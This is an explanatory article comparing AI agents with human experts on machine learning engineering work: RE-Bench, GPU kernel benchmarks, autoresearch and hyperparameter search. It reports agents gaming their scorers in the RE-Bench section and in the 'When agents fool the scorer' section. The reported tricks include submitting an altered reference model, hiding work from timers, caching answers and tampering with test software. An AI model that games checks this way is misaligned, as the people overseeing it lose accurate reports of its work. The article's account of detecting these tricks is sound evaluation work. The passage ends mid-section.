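# Machine learning engineering tasks on which AI agents match or beat human experts

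## How AI agents and human experts are compared on machine learning engineering

Machine learning engineering is the work of building, training, tuning and speeding up machine learning models and the code they run on. Researchers measure how well AI agents do this work by giving agents and skilled engineers the same tasks and comparing the results. Agents now win by a wide margin on some tasks, such as making a training script run faster, but lose on others, such as answering an open research question. Researchers disagree about which features of a task decide the outcome, partly because "beating an expert" has meant several different things.

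### The engineer and the agent

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), a study based on interviews with working engineers, divides their work into four tasks. Engineers collect and label data. They experiment with models and features (the model's inputs), usually to improve a metric such as accuracy. They evaluate each new model on data it wasn't trained on, and deploy it if it does well enough. They monitor deployed models for failures, some of which they patch with hand-written rules.

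An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, writing and executing code without step-by-step human direction. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and a procedure for trying solutions. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes a fairly typical setup in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). The agent could run Python code and shell commands, set a time limit on a process and submit its work. On machine learning tasks, it could also score its current solution and list its earlier scores.

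Scaffolds differ in how they pick the next step. In one of METR's scaffolds, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that don't, and rates all six. The scaffold then runs the command with the highest average rating. METR used a different scaffold, AIDE, for machine learning tasks because it did better in early trials. The choice of scaffold affects results a good deal, so every result measures the combination of a model and a scaffold.

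An attempt is roughly a loop in which the agent edits some code, runs it and asks for a score, then edits again until its time runs out. The scorer is whatever supplies the score, whether a program, a test or a person. Feedback time is the wait between making an attempt and learning its score. A verifiable task is one that an automatic scorer can grade against a fixed measure.

### What "beating an expert" can mean

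Some human baselines are timed attempts by recruited experts, and the result then depends on which expert the agent is compared with. If nine engineers try a task, an agent can beat the median engineer and still lose to four of them, and beating the best of the nine is harder still. METR put DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, level with an expert at the 24th percentile when both had eight hours. Such an expert beats about a quarter of the others. This result reflects real skill, but it is far below what most people would call "human level".

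A competition ranking compares the agent with everyone who entered a public contest, such as those on the website Kaggle. These contests have many entrants, some of whom work for weeks and others for an evening, so a place in the top tenth depends partly on who entered.

Beating the best published result means outdoing everyone who has tried, but it may take only a small improvement, because the record and its code are often public and the agent may be allowed to start from them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time, and new records build on old ones. An agent that slightly improves on such a record has beaten the best human result without having to reproduce the work behind it. In April 2026, METR published a classification of the speedrun's contributions by whether they came from people or agents.

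Within a company, the baseline is the system already in use. The engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* typically checked whether a new model scored better than the production model had when it was evaluated. The production model might be the result of years of tuning or one hurried afternoon. An agent that beats it is useful either way, but the skill required depends on how much room for improvement the model left.

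### RE-Bench as a worked case

RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Benchmark, compares AI agents with human experts working under a time limit. METR released it in 2024, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published it the following year. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes seven tasks, called environments, and 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

Each environment gives the solver a poor starting solution, or almost none, and a metric to improve. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, Neev Parikh, one of the benchmark's authors, said the designers wanted solvers to make some progress quickly, but also wanted even very strong solvers to have room to improve. They avoided problems whose solutions were widely available online. They also limited the hardware, so every environment can run on six GPUs or fewer, and one needs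 none. The public code repository, METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), lists each environment's metric and the values achieved by the starting solution and the reference solution, a strong solution that sets the top of the scale. In the table, loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Environment | What the solver must do | Measure | Start | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behaviour | Log of runtime | 272 s | 94 s |
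| Optimize a kernel | Speed up a GPU kernel (a small program for one operation on a graphics processor) that computes running totals | Log of runtime | 4.76 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Fix embedding | Repair a language model whose internal word representations are scrambled | Log of (loss − 1.5) | Loss 10.5 | Loss 2.8 |
| Restricted architecture | Build a text predictor without using division or exponentiation | Log of (loss − 1.5) | Loss 7.64 | Loss 4.6 |
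| Scaling law experiment | Predict the best model size and training length for a large run, using only runs at most a fiftieth as big | Loss at the chosen setting, plus error in the predicted loss | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Turn a small, old language model into a chatbot by reinforcement learning | Win rate, with another language model as judge | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Scaffold for Rust | Prompt and scaffold GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the Rust programming language | Share solved of 175 problems | 0.00 | 0.13 |

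Some of these tasks are ordinary jobs. Companies that train large models fit scaling laws all the time, because they cannot afford to repeat a full-sized run with different settings. Others are contrived, as Parikh admitted. One is to build a language model without division, which no engineer has to do in practice. Division is banned because standard components such as layer normalisation need it, so the solver has to work out what those components do and get the same effect another way. In the embedding task, the representations of different words in a large model have been swapped. The solver is told that the model is corrupted but not how, and has a smaller intact model to work with.

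All seven RE-Bench tasks are limited to improving a metric that someone else chose. None involves collecting data, deciding whether a model is worth building, or maintaining one in use.

### The score

Milliseconds and win rates do not average, so METR rescales them. Write *m* for the measure in the table:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{m - m_{\text{start}}}{m_{\text{reference}} - m_{\text{start}}}$$

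The starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. For the fine-tuning script, *m* is the natural logarithm of the runtime in seconds, so the starting solution has *m* = ln 272 ≈ 5.61 and the reference solution has *m* = ln 94 ≈ 4.54. An engineer who cut the runtime to 160 seconds would have *m* = ln 160 ≈ 5.08 and a score of (5.08 − 5.61) / (4.54 − 5.61), or about 0.5.

Measured in plain seconds, the same engineer would have closed 63% of the gap. With the logarithm, equal proportional cuts in runtime add equal amounts to the score, so halving the runtime adds about 0.65 whether the script takes four minutes or one. Scores can exceed 1, but each further 0.65 in this environment requires halving the runtime again.

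A score of 1 means that a solver matched the task's reference solution. Parikh said that the person who designed each task also wrote that solution, reading up on the best techniques and working on it for a few days or perhaps a week. A solver who scores 1 in eight hours has therefore matched a specialist who had much more time and had chosen the problem.

The score is still an easily measured proxy for what the designers want, and an agent can raise it in ways they did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming. One agent described in the interview had to speed up a script that trains a model. It slightly altered the reference model that came with the task and submitted that as its own output, reducing training time to zero. METR therefore reads some runs by hand as well as collecting the scores.

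### How the experts did

METR recruited its experts from its staff's professional networks, applicants for its research jobs, and graduate students. It matched them to environments based on their backgrounds. The experts used nearly the same machine setup as the agents, and they could browse the web and use language models. METR asked them to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could by eight hours.

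Wijk and colleagues report that 82% of the 71 attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. METR reports that the average score at eight hours was 0.64. On the fine-tuning script, a score of 0.64 would mean a runtime of about 138 seconds.

Given these figures, whether an agent "beats an expert" depends on the comparison. An agent that scores 0.8 comfortably beats the average expert but does worse than the reference solution and the roughly one quarter of attempts that reached it.

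### Results by time budget

People and agents use time differently, so RE-Bench compares them at several time budgets. Parikh's team considered setting budgets in dollars but chose hours because they were simpler. An agent's hour costs far less than an engineer's, and a fair dollar comparison would have to let each side choose how to split its money between labour and computing.

Agents in 2024 did badly at long stretches of work, so METR let them split their time budget into separate runs and counted only the best one. An eight-hour budget allows 16 half-hour runs. This method is called best-of-*k*, where *k* is the number of runs. It can greatly help a weak agent. An agent that finds a good solution in one run out of ten, and nothing otherwise, will find at least one in 16 runs about four times in five. Parikh said that 16 short runs did much better than one eight-hour run for every model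 they tested.

METR did the same for people, using attempts by different individuals. The 32-hour human score is the best result from four experts who each worked for eight hours, averaged over many random draws of four.

Wijk and colleagues found that the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had a two-hour budget. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours.

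The fourfold lead is less dramatic than it sounds, because the experts spent most of those two hours reading the problem, the code and the literature. Their scores were still low, so a large multiple of them means little. Agents wrote and ran a first solution within minutes. The experts later overtook them because the reading helped them, while the agents tended to return to whatever they had tried at the start. The reversal is therefore good evidence that the agents of 2024 were fast but could not build on their own work for long. It is weaker evidence of how far ahead or behind they were at any given hour, since that depends on best-of-*k* and on baselines that have also drawn criticism.

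Best-of-*k* also requires a scorer. Without one, the agent would finish its eight hours with 16 solutions and no way to tell which to keep.

### Results by environment

An average over seven such different tasks can hide problems with individual ones. In the scaling law experiment, the solver cannot see its score while working and a guess can turn out well by luck, so taking the best of many runs rewards the luckiest guess. METR dropped the task from its DeepSeek-V3 evaluation for this reason. Google DeepMind, which runs RE-Bench on its own models, keeps the task but averages the runs instead of picking the best.

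Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers five of the environments, leaving out the two that need internet access. Each agent had 16 two-hour attempts, or 32 hours in total. Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as the earlier Gemini 2.5 models on three environments and roughly twice as high on the other two, the scaling law experiment and the fine-tuning script. Because the gains were limited to two environments, they are hard to describe as a general rise in engineering skill.

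Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average of 1.27, up from 1.04 for the previous release. The new model also extended its predecessor's lead on the script, cutting the runtime to 47 seconds, half the reference solution's 94. The company describes this as double the human baseline score. On the logarithmic scale in METR's repository, the score is about 1.65, still far better than the task designer's result. Google DeepMind nonetheless judged the average too low to trigger an alert about automated AI research under its safety policy.

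### What has happened since

The published time-budget results describe models from 2024 and are out of date as a guide to what agents can do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gathers METR's later run logs on the seven environments, with each run scored as a pass or a fail. This is cruder than a normalised score, because a run that gets most of the way earns no credit. Among 2024 models, OpenAI's o1-preview passed about 1% of its runs and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) passed 9%. Later results rose unevenly, with GPT-5 passing 38% and GPT-5.3-Codex only 25%. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had the highest pass rate at 97%, which leaves the benchmark little room to measure further improvement.

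Agents have improved more slowly, if at all, at the rest of the job. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but are significantly weaker at challenges that need strategic judgment. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though some components had been automated with people still involved.

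RE-Bench cannot explain this split by itself, because it has only seven tasks, all of which are scored automatically and fit into a working day. The tasks differ in how familiar they are (one bans division, while another is a routine fine-tuning job) and in whether the solver sees its score. Researchers have drawn on other experiments to explain the split, and they have arrived at five views.

- Fast and reliable scoring decides, because an agent that learns within minutes whether a change helped can try far more changes than any engineer.
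- Familiarity decides, because agents do well on work that resembles what they met in training and badly when a task needs a method nobody has written down.
- Length and cost decide, so that the best predictor is an agent's time horizon, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page defines as the human working time of tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time.
- Judgment is a separate ability, and skill at raising a score does not bring with it skill at choosing a research question or telling whether a result means anything.
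- Vague work can become scored work, so the boundary lies wherever people have so far managed to write a good enough scorer.

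## The view that fast, reliable scoring decides: GPU kernels

If fast, reliable scoring decides the outcome, an agent can beat a better human engineer by making more attempts. GPU kernels are a natural test of this view because a computer can run and time one in seconds, and the faster of two kernels with the same output is clearly better.

### The case for the view

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a general form of this idea, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, whereas anyone can invent a diet in a sentence but finding out whether it improves people's health takes years. Wei calls a task verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and scores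 rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all of these properties within a few years.

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei points out, hard-to-verify benchmarks are unlikely to become popular. The popular benchmarks therefore include hardly any hard-to-verify tasks to compare with the solved ones.

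Wei's law is about training. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for search, in which a trained model proposes solutions, a program scores them, and the model tries to improve on the better ones. The researchers work on computer systems at UC Berkeley, on problems such as scheduling jobs across many machines. In one case study, the search found a way to rebalance work among GPUs that ran five times faster than the best-known method. Each case study took a few hours and cost no more than tens of dollars.

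Cheng and colleagues recommend this kind of search when the change is confined to a small piece of code, when it is easy to tell whether two solutions do the same job and which is better, and when evaluation is fast and cheap. A search may need hundreds or thousands of attempts, so if each one takes many hours and hundreds of dollars to evaluate, the whole project can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

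In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI agents can often complete very large software engineering (SWE) tasks that are "easy-and-cheap-to-verify", especially those that need few new ideas. Easy verification helps with both training and search, because companies can train models on such tasks and an agent can write its own tests and keep revising its work against them. The agent still makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them before they do lasting damage.

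Greenblatt suspects that performance drops most sharply when agents can't check their own work, even if the company could check it during training. If so, feedback during the job matters more than training. Greenblatt bases this on an impression from using the models and offers no measurements.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose that one attempt in 50 beats the expert's solution, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of at least one win in *n* attempts is

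$$P(\text{win}) = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50}\right)^n$$

Ten attempts give an 18% chance of a win, and 100 give 87%. The chance passes one half at the 35th attempt. If an agent can write and score an attempt in five minutes, it reaches that point in about three hours. Cheng and colleagues mention that a single cycle can take more than 12 hours when the job is compressing a model's weights. At 12 hours each, an equally skilled agent would need two and a half weeks to make 35 attempts.

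Now suppose that the scorer wrongly passes 5% of bad attempts. Out of 100 attempts, two beat the expert, but about five of the other 98 also pass. Only two of the seven apparent wins, or 29%, are real. Making more attempts doesn't improve this share, since 1,000 attempts yield about 20 real wins and 49 false ones.

More attempts can even make the outcome worse. An agent usually keeps the solution with the best score, and a program that skips some of the work tends to run faster than one that does all of it. If false wins always outscore real ones, the search ends with a false win if any attempt produces one. The chance of that is 39% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100.

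A second check helps if it catches mistakes the first one misses. If it independently rejected 95% of the remaining false wins, the share of wins that are real would rise from 29% to 89%. Running the same flawed test twice would not help, because the same bad attempts would pass again.

### What makes a kernel slow

A graphics processor has thousands of small arithmetic units and a large main memory. In many operations, moving numbers between the two takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a neural network layer multiplies two matrices and adds a third to the result. If each step has its own kernel, the multiplication kernel writes its whole product to main memory and the addition kernel reads it back. A single "fused" kernel can avoid both transfers by doing the addition while the product is still in the small, fast memory on the chip.

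Idle hardware is the other main cause of slowness. Arithmetic units sit idle when their data hasn't arrived, or when the programmer has divided the work into pieces that don't fill the chip. Engineers therefore cut large matrices into tiles that fit in the fast memory, and load the next tile while the units work on the current one. The best tile size depends on the chip, the number format and the shape of the matrices, so even an expert usually has to time several.

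There is a limit to how fast a kernel can run. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a kernel benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimate this limit, which they call the "speed of light", as

$$T_{\text{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

The formula takes the larger of the two times rather than their sum because a good kernel computes and moves data at the same time. One of the benchmark's problems is a fused multiplication and addition that moves about 126 megabytes. NVIDIA's B200 chip can move that much in about 0.016 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes longer, so the estimated minimum is the arithmetic time of about 0.06 milliseconds. The estimate ignores shortcuts that depend on the values being processed, such as compressing repeated data.

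Most code is far from its limit. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool behind these estimates, puts the average gap for ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, at 10 to 36 times, depending on the type of problem.

### Checking and timing a rewrite

Each problem in SOL-ExecBench comes with plain PyTorch code that defines the right answer. The scorer runs this code and the new kernel on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. It allows small differences, because computers round their results and a kernel that adds numbers in a different order will round them differently. The tolerance has to be loose enough to accept good kernels but tight enough to stop a kernel from saving time by calculating less precisely. For most problems, Lin and colleagues run the PyTorch code repeatedly on random inputs to find the tolerance required, then add a 25% margin.

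The scorer then times the kernel. It does ten warm-up runs and 50 timed ones, repeats this three times and takes the average. It also locks the chip's clock speed, because a faster clock would make the kernel look faster. Before each timed run, it clears a fast memory called the cache so that data left over from the previous run can't speed up the next.

The benchmark compares the kernel's time, $T_k$, with the hardware limit and with the time of an already optimised baseline, $T_b$:

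$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5 and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that takes 60 scores 0.83. An incorrect kernel scores zero however fast it is.

An agent also gets diagnostic feedback from this process. If the kernel doesn't compile, the compiler's error message often points to the line at fault. If it runs correctly but slowly, a profiler shows where the time went. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system built around this feedback. Its agents plan a change, write the kernel, compile it, test it, tune settings such as tile size, and profile the result. They then use the profile to plan the next version. If the arithmetic units are waiting for data, for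 instance, the agent might fuse two steps or change the tiles.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

In the original RE-Bench trials, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a different kernel that was faster than any written by the nine experts who attempted the task. Wijk and colleagues also report that most agent solutions across the benchmark scored close to zero, but that agents submitted new ones over ten times as fast as people did. This fits the arithmetic above, in which many attempts make up for poor odds on each one.

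In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which turns this into a general method. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores any version of it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a pool of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and the evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the method to code that computes on encrypted data, adds that only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the pool. AlphaEvolve also tries to keep the pool varied so that the search doesn't settle too early on one design. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists matrix multiplication kernels, data centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses.

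MaxKernel writes kernels for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Wang and colleagues tested it on *JAXBench* (2026), a set of 50 tasks, some of which also have kernels written by experts. The table compares MaxKernel's kernels with the experts' on eight of these tasks, giving each kernel's speedup over the code that Google's standard compiler produces.

| Kernel | Expert-written | MaxKernel, best of five runs |
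|---|---|---|
| Flash attention | 2.47× | 2.37× |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40× | 2.51× |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26× | 3.87× |
| Sparse attention | 2.45× | 5.03× |
| Paged attention | 2.41× | 6.74× |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65× | 1.42× |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03× | 1.03× |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69× | 2.39× |
| Geometric mean | 2.43× | 2.69× |

MaxKernel won four of the eight, lost three and tied on plain matrix multiplication, where no kernel was much faster than the compiler's. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues give different average speedups over the compiler's code, 2.32 times for MaxKernel and 2.02 times for the experts. On either set of figures, MaxKernel's kernels were 11% to 15% faster than the experts' on average.

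Eight kernels are also too few for a stable average. The experts would lead by 2.43 to 2.36 if paged attention were excluded, while MaxKernel would lead by 2.94 to 2.21 if ragged paged attention were excluded. MaxKernel seems to have been about level with the experts overall, but far better or worse on individual kernels.

The other results in *MaxKernel* help explain why agents do well. Wang and colleagues asked the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write 100 independent kernels for each of the 50 tasks without letting it run them, and kept the fastest correct one. On 40 of the tasks, none of the 100 worked. When the model could compile, test and profile its work over five rounds, it produced a correct kernel for 48 tasks in a typical run. The best of five such runs covered all 50, with an average speedup of 1.62 times.

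This is good evidence for the fast-scoring view and against the idea that agents simply remember good kernels from training. Whatever the model remembered wasn't enough to write a working kernel for most tasks, and Wang and colleagues kept hand-tuned kernels out of the material it could look up. However, the agents that received feedback could also consult programming guides, so some of the gain may come from those.

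SOL-ExecBench, released by NVIDIA in March 2026, is larger, with 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. By November, an Amazon system led three of the benchmark's four public leaderboards. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the baseline on the 209 problems the team entered. By then, there were also reported results on all 235 problems for several other agent systems, including DuoDiscover.

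NVIDIA created the baselines for these results with its own AI agents, which could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. The leaderboards therefore show that agents have become much better at writing kernels, but not how far ahead of a good human kernel engineer they are. The agents' kernels could also be much faster. On the two collections of ordinary problems, CompoundingKernel's were about four times as fast as the baseline, while a perfect kernel would be about ten times as fast.

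### Measurement as the bottleneck

CompoundingKernel runs a separate search for each problem. Each search starts from the plain PyTorch code and is given no fast kernels to copy, but the underlying model, Claude Opus 5.5, was trained on public code and its agents could browse the web. A controller agent reads an archive of all the correct kernels found so far. It then either picks one to improve or proposes a new design, and gives a worker agent a direction to try. The worker writes a kernel, compiles it and times it on a B200 GPU. Programs outside the model check whether the kernel is correct, and every correct kernel goes into the archive, even if it is slow.

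Keeping the slow kernels was useful. On one problem, the controller asked a worker to replace part of a kernel that ran 9.7 times as fast as the baseline. With the first replacement, the kernel ran only 1.5 times as fast as the baseline. A second worker found the cause of the slowdown and reached 7.1 times, and a third combined the new part with the best kernel at the time to reach 14.0, a new record for the search. Descendants of that kernel eventually reached 27.4, about 10% faster than the best kernel without the slow ancestor, which reached 24.9.

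Each of these attempts starts from what earlier ones found, so the arithmetic above, which assumes independent attempts, doesn't apply to them. This also makes an unreliable score more harmful, because later workers may build on a kernel that never worked.

At its largest, the system ran more than a thousand agents at once. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Each agent reserved a GPU while compiling its code, which doesn't need one. The team moved compilation out of the reserved time, made several other changes, and restarted the agents. The system then scored 3.6 times as many kernels per hour on the same GPUs. Adding agents before these changes would probably have lengthened the queue.

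Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limits this kind of search. They haven't tested this directly by varying the number of agents, and they can't say how much any single change contributed to the improvement. But one of their controlled comparisons supports the conclusion. They compared the controller with a fixed formula for choosing which kernel to improve, giving each 24 hours. The controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, and it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When the team counted only as many of the controller's attempts as the formula had made, the controller was ahead on 15 problems and behind on 23. Its advantage came from making more attempts, with no sign that it chose better ones.

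Extra knowledge didn't help in the same way. Agents that had to use reference documents and skills produced final kernels about 2% slower than agents that could choose whether to use them. As with the formula comparison, the team ran this experiment only once, on an early version of the system.

Returns to extra attempts still fell quickly. Across all 235 problems, the first 2% of the kernels the system scored produced 81% of the total improvement. The remaining 98% mostly affected leaderboard places where the competition was close.

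### When agents fool the scorer

The main objection to these results is that kernel scorers have passed kernels that don't do the required computation. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system that it said could make kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels exploited a flaw in the evaluation code, and Sakana acknowledged the problem. Qu and colleagues cite a later re-evaluation of KernelBench, an older benchmark, in which stricter checks lowered the best model's result from 1.43 times the original speed to 0.88 times.

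Agents have kept finding such flaws. When NVIDIA ran its own agents on SOL-ExecBench, its checks flagged 14.5% of their submissions as cheating. Lin and colleagues sort the tricks into three types. Some kernels hid part of their work from the timer. Others stored an answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. The third type interfered with the testing software or calculated at lower precision than the problem required.

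To block these tricks, the scorer now supplies fresh inputs for each run, checks correctness several times with random data, runs each kernel in isolation and checks for tampering with the timer. A second language model reads the code before it runs, and a person reviews any kernel that might become a new baseline. The benchmark also bans a technique for running several operations at once, even though it has legitimate uses, because agents had used it to hide work.

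CompoundingKernel's agents cheated too. The team caught several tricks during the run and added checks for them before submitting kernels. On the problem with the slow ancestor, many kernels ran short timing tests on first use to choose between versions of their code. The team later banned these tests. Removing them reduced speed by 6%, which the search soon recovered.

The team also tested kernels on input sizes that the benchmark doesn't include. On one problem, the fastest kernel found so far had a 5.7-fold speedup over the baseline but failed on some of these sizes. Fixing it reduced the speedup to 4.2-fold, but continuing the search from the corrected kernel raised it to 15.2-fold.

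In both cases the agents' final results were only slightly worse under a stricter scorer, which suggests that most of their speed didn't come from cheating. The objection is therefore stronger against the claims of early 2025 than against these later results. It still applies to the later results, because the median CompoundingKernel program is about 7,000 lines long and no one can read such programs as fast as agents write them. Qu and colleagues rely on tests and don't claim to have proved that their kernels are correct on every input.

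MaxKernel fixes its tests before the agents start, so the agents can't weaken them. Its check is looser in that it allows errors of around 10% on a few tasks, but none of the eight kernels in the comparison with experts is among those tasks.

### What else kernels have in common

Kernels are easy to score, but they are also small, self-contained and easy to divide among many workers. A reply to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong argues that being easy to divide explains much of agents' success on easily checked work, since a large team of people who each knew little about a project could also finish it if each fixed one failing test. Greenblatt broadly agreed. CompoundingKernel closely resembles such a team, because its workers remember nothing and each makes one change to a kernel from the archive. Its results therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from fast scoring and how much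 from dividing the work.

Whether a task is easy to verify may also depend as much on the agent as on the task. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that a task may look unverifiable today partly because of what current models can't do. A better model might write a good test where an earlier one could not, and the same task would then count as easy to verify.

Greenblatt's own trials show that agents can lack good ideas even when scoring is easy. In one, agents tried to improve something people had already optimised well, on an AI research task that was easy to verify with few resources. They made as much progress as a strong professional would in somewhere between a few days and a little over a week. But they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

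Not much of AI research resembles kernel writing either. Greenblatt thinks agents can already check their own work cheaply when they speed up an experiment to a precise specification, build simple internal tools, or test prompts against a good benchmark. Many improvements to a full-scale training run can't be checked this way, because testing them requires an expensive experiment.

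## Fast scoring in model training: hyperparameters, training speed and post-training

Timing a kernel takes seconds, but scoring a change to a training recipe requires training a model, which takes minutes for a toy model and weeks for a large one. If agents win because scoring is fast, their advantage should shrink as training runs get longer. Three tasks provide a rough test of this, ordered from the fastest feedback to the slowest: hyperparameter search on a small model, a public contest in training speed, and post-training.

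### Classical hyperparameter search

A hyperparameter is a setting that an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. The simplest way to choose several hyperparameters is grid search, which trains a model with every combination of a few values for each. Testing five values for each of six hyperparameters takes 15,625 training runs.

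Random search picks hyperparameter values at random. It tends to beat a grid of the same size because usually only a few hyperparameters matter much. A nine-run grid over two hyperparameters tries only three values of each, while nine random runs try nine. With 59 random runs, there is a 95% chance that at least one will land in the best 5% of the search space, however many hyperparameters there are.

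Unlike these two methods, Bayesian optimisation learns from earlier runs. After each run, it fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a setting with a high predicted score, or one whose score is uncertain enough that it might be high. A popular version called TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) divides past runs into a good group and the rest, and tries settings that are common in the good group and rare in the other. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, draws a batch of settings from a normal distribution. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best of the batch and widens it in the directions that led to better scores.

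For all of these methods, a person must first list the hyperparameters and their permitted ranges. If the list contains only the learning rate and the batch size, the search can't test a different kind of layer.

### How autoresearch works

An agent that can edit the training code doesn't need a list. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small open-source project that applies this idea to one GPU, one file of code and one metric. A person writes the instructions and fixes the data and the scoring code. The agent then repeats five steps:

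1. It reads the training code and the results so far, and proposes a change.
2. It edits the file, either adjusting a number or rewriting part of the model.
3. It trains a small language model for five minutes.
4. It checks the validation loss, meaning the loss on text the model didn't train on.
5. It keeps the change if the loss fell, and otherwise restores the old code.

The five-minute limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. It also makes very different changes comparable, because a bigger model scores better only if it makes up for its slower training within the same five minutes. But the best recipe depends on the hardware, since a faster GPU can do more training in that time.

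*Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that in 12 hours, agents made 110 changes to nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small language models. The changes lowered the validation loss without slowing training.

Autoresearch is a greedy search, which means it builds only on the best version so far. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five more elaborate strategies on 18 machine learning research tasks, in areas such as privacy and continual learning. Every strategy used GPT-5.4 and had 100 attempts per task. Autoresearch's average improvement was 0.192 on a normalised scale, almost as much as the best strategy's 0.193. That strategy pursued several lines of work at once.

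Autoresearch did well on tasks where small edits often helped, and stalled where few did. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts greedily and branches out when progress stops, and it beat both leaders. They also found no significant link between the computing time an agent used and its final result. So a fast scorer is most useful when many small improvements are available. These comparisons are between agents, so they don't show how an engineer would have done on the same tasks.

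### Agents against classical algorithms

A fast scorer helps any search method, with or without a language model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares the two kinds of search, using autoresearch to tune a small language model under a fixed compute budget.

CMA-ES and TPE consistently beat the agents when both searched the same list of hyperparameters. The results depended most on avoiding settings that made the GPU run out of memory, because a crashed run wastes an attempt, and less on how varied the settings were. Letting the agents edit the code directly narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

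The agents had trouble keeping track of the search from one trial to the next. CMA-ES does this with a few numbers that record the centre, size and shape of its cloud of candidate settings. Centaur, a hybrid built for the study, shows these numbers to a language model. It got the best result in the study, and even with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters it beat every purely classical or purely language-model method.

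This result counts somewhat against the fast-scoring view, because the agents lost to algorithms well over a decade old that had the same scorer and compute. An engineer can run TPE too, so when an agent beats someone tuning by hand, the reason may only be that the person didn't use the right tool. But the study covers one small model and agents from early 2026, and a person had already chosen which hyperparameters to tune, which is a large part of the skill.

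### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun has a public record to beat, unlike Karpathy's loop, which has no built-in human comparison. Participants race to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of one) is about 3.8%. METR (2026) treats such contests as useful evidence because agents' contributions can be compared with human progress over time.

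The earlier tracks measured wall-clock time. Track 3, which Prime Intellect used for its experiments, counts training steps instead. The model, data and architecture are fixed, and participants may change only the optimiser and related settings, such as how the weights are initialised and how the learning rate changes during training.

An optimiser turns the gradient, which indicates how each weight should change to reduce the loss, into an actual update. The contest's reference optimiser, Muon, treats each layer's update as a matrix and evens out the strength of its different directions, so that a few strong ones don't drown out the rest. It does this with a repeated calculation called Newton–Schulz iteration. In one version, each round replaces a direction's strength σ with

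$$2\sigma - 1.5\sigma^3 + 0.5\sigma^5$$

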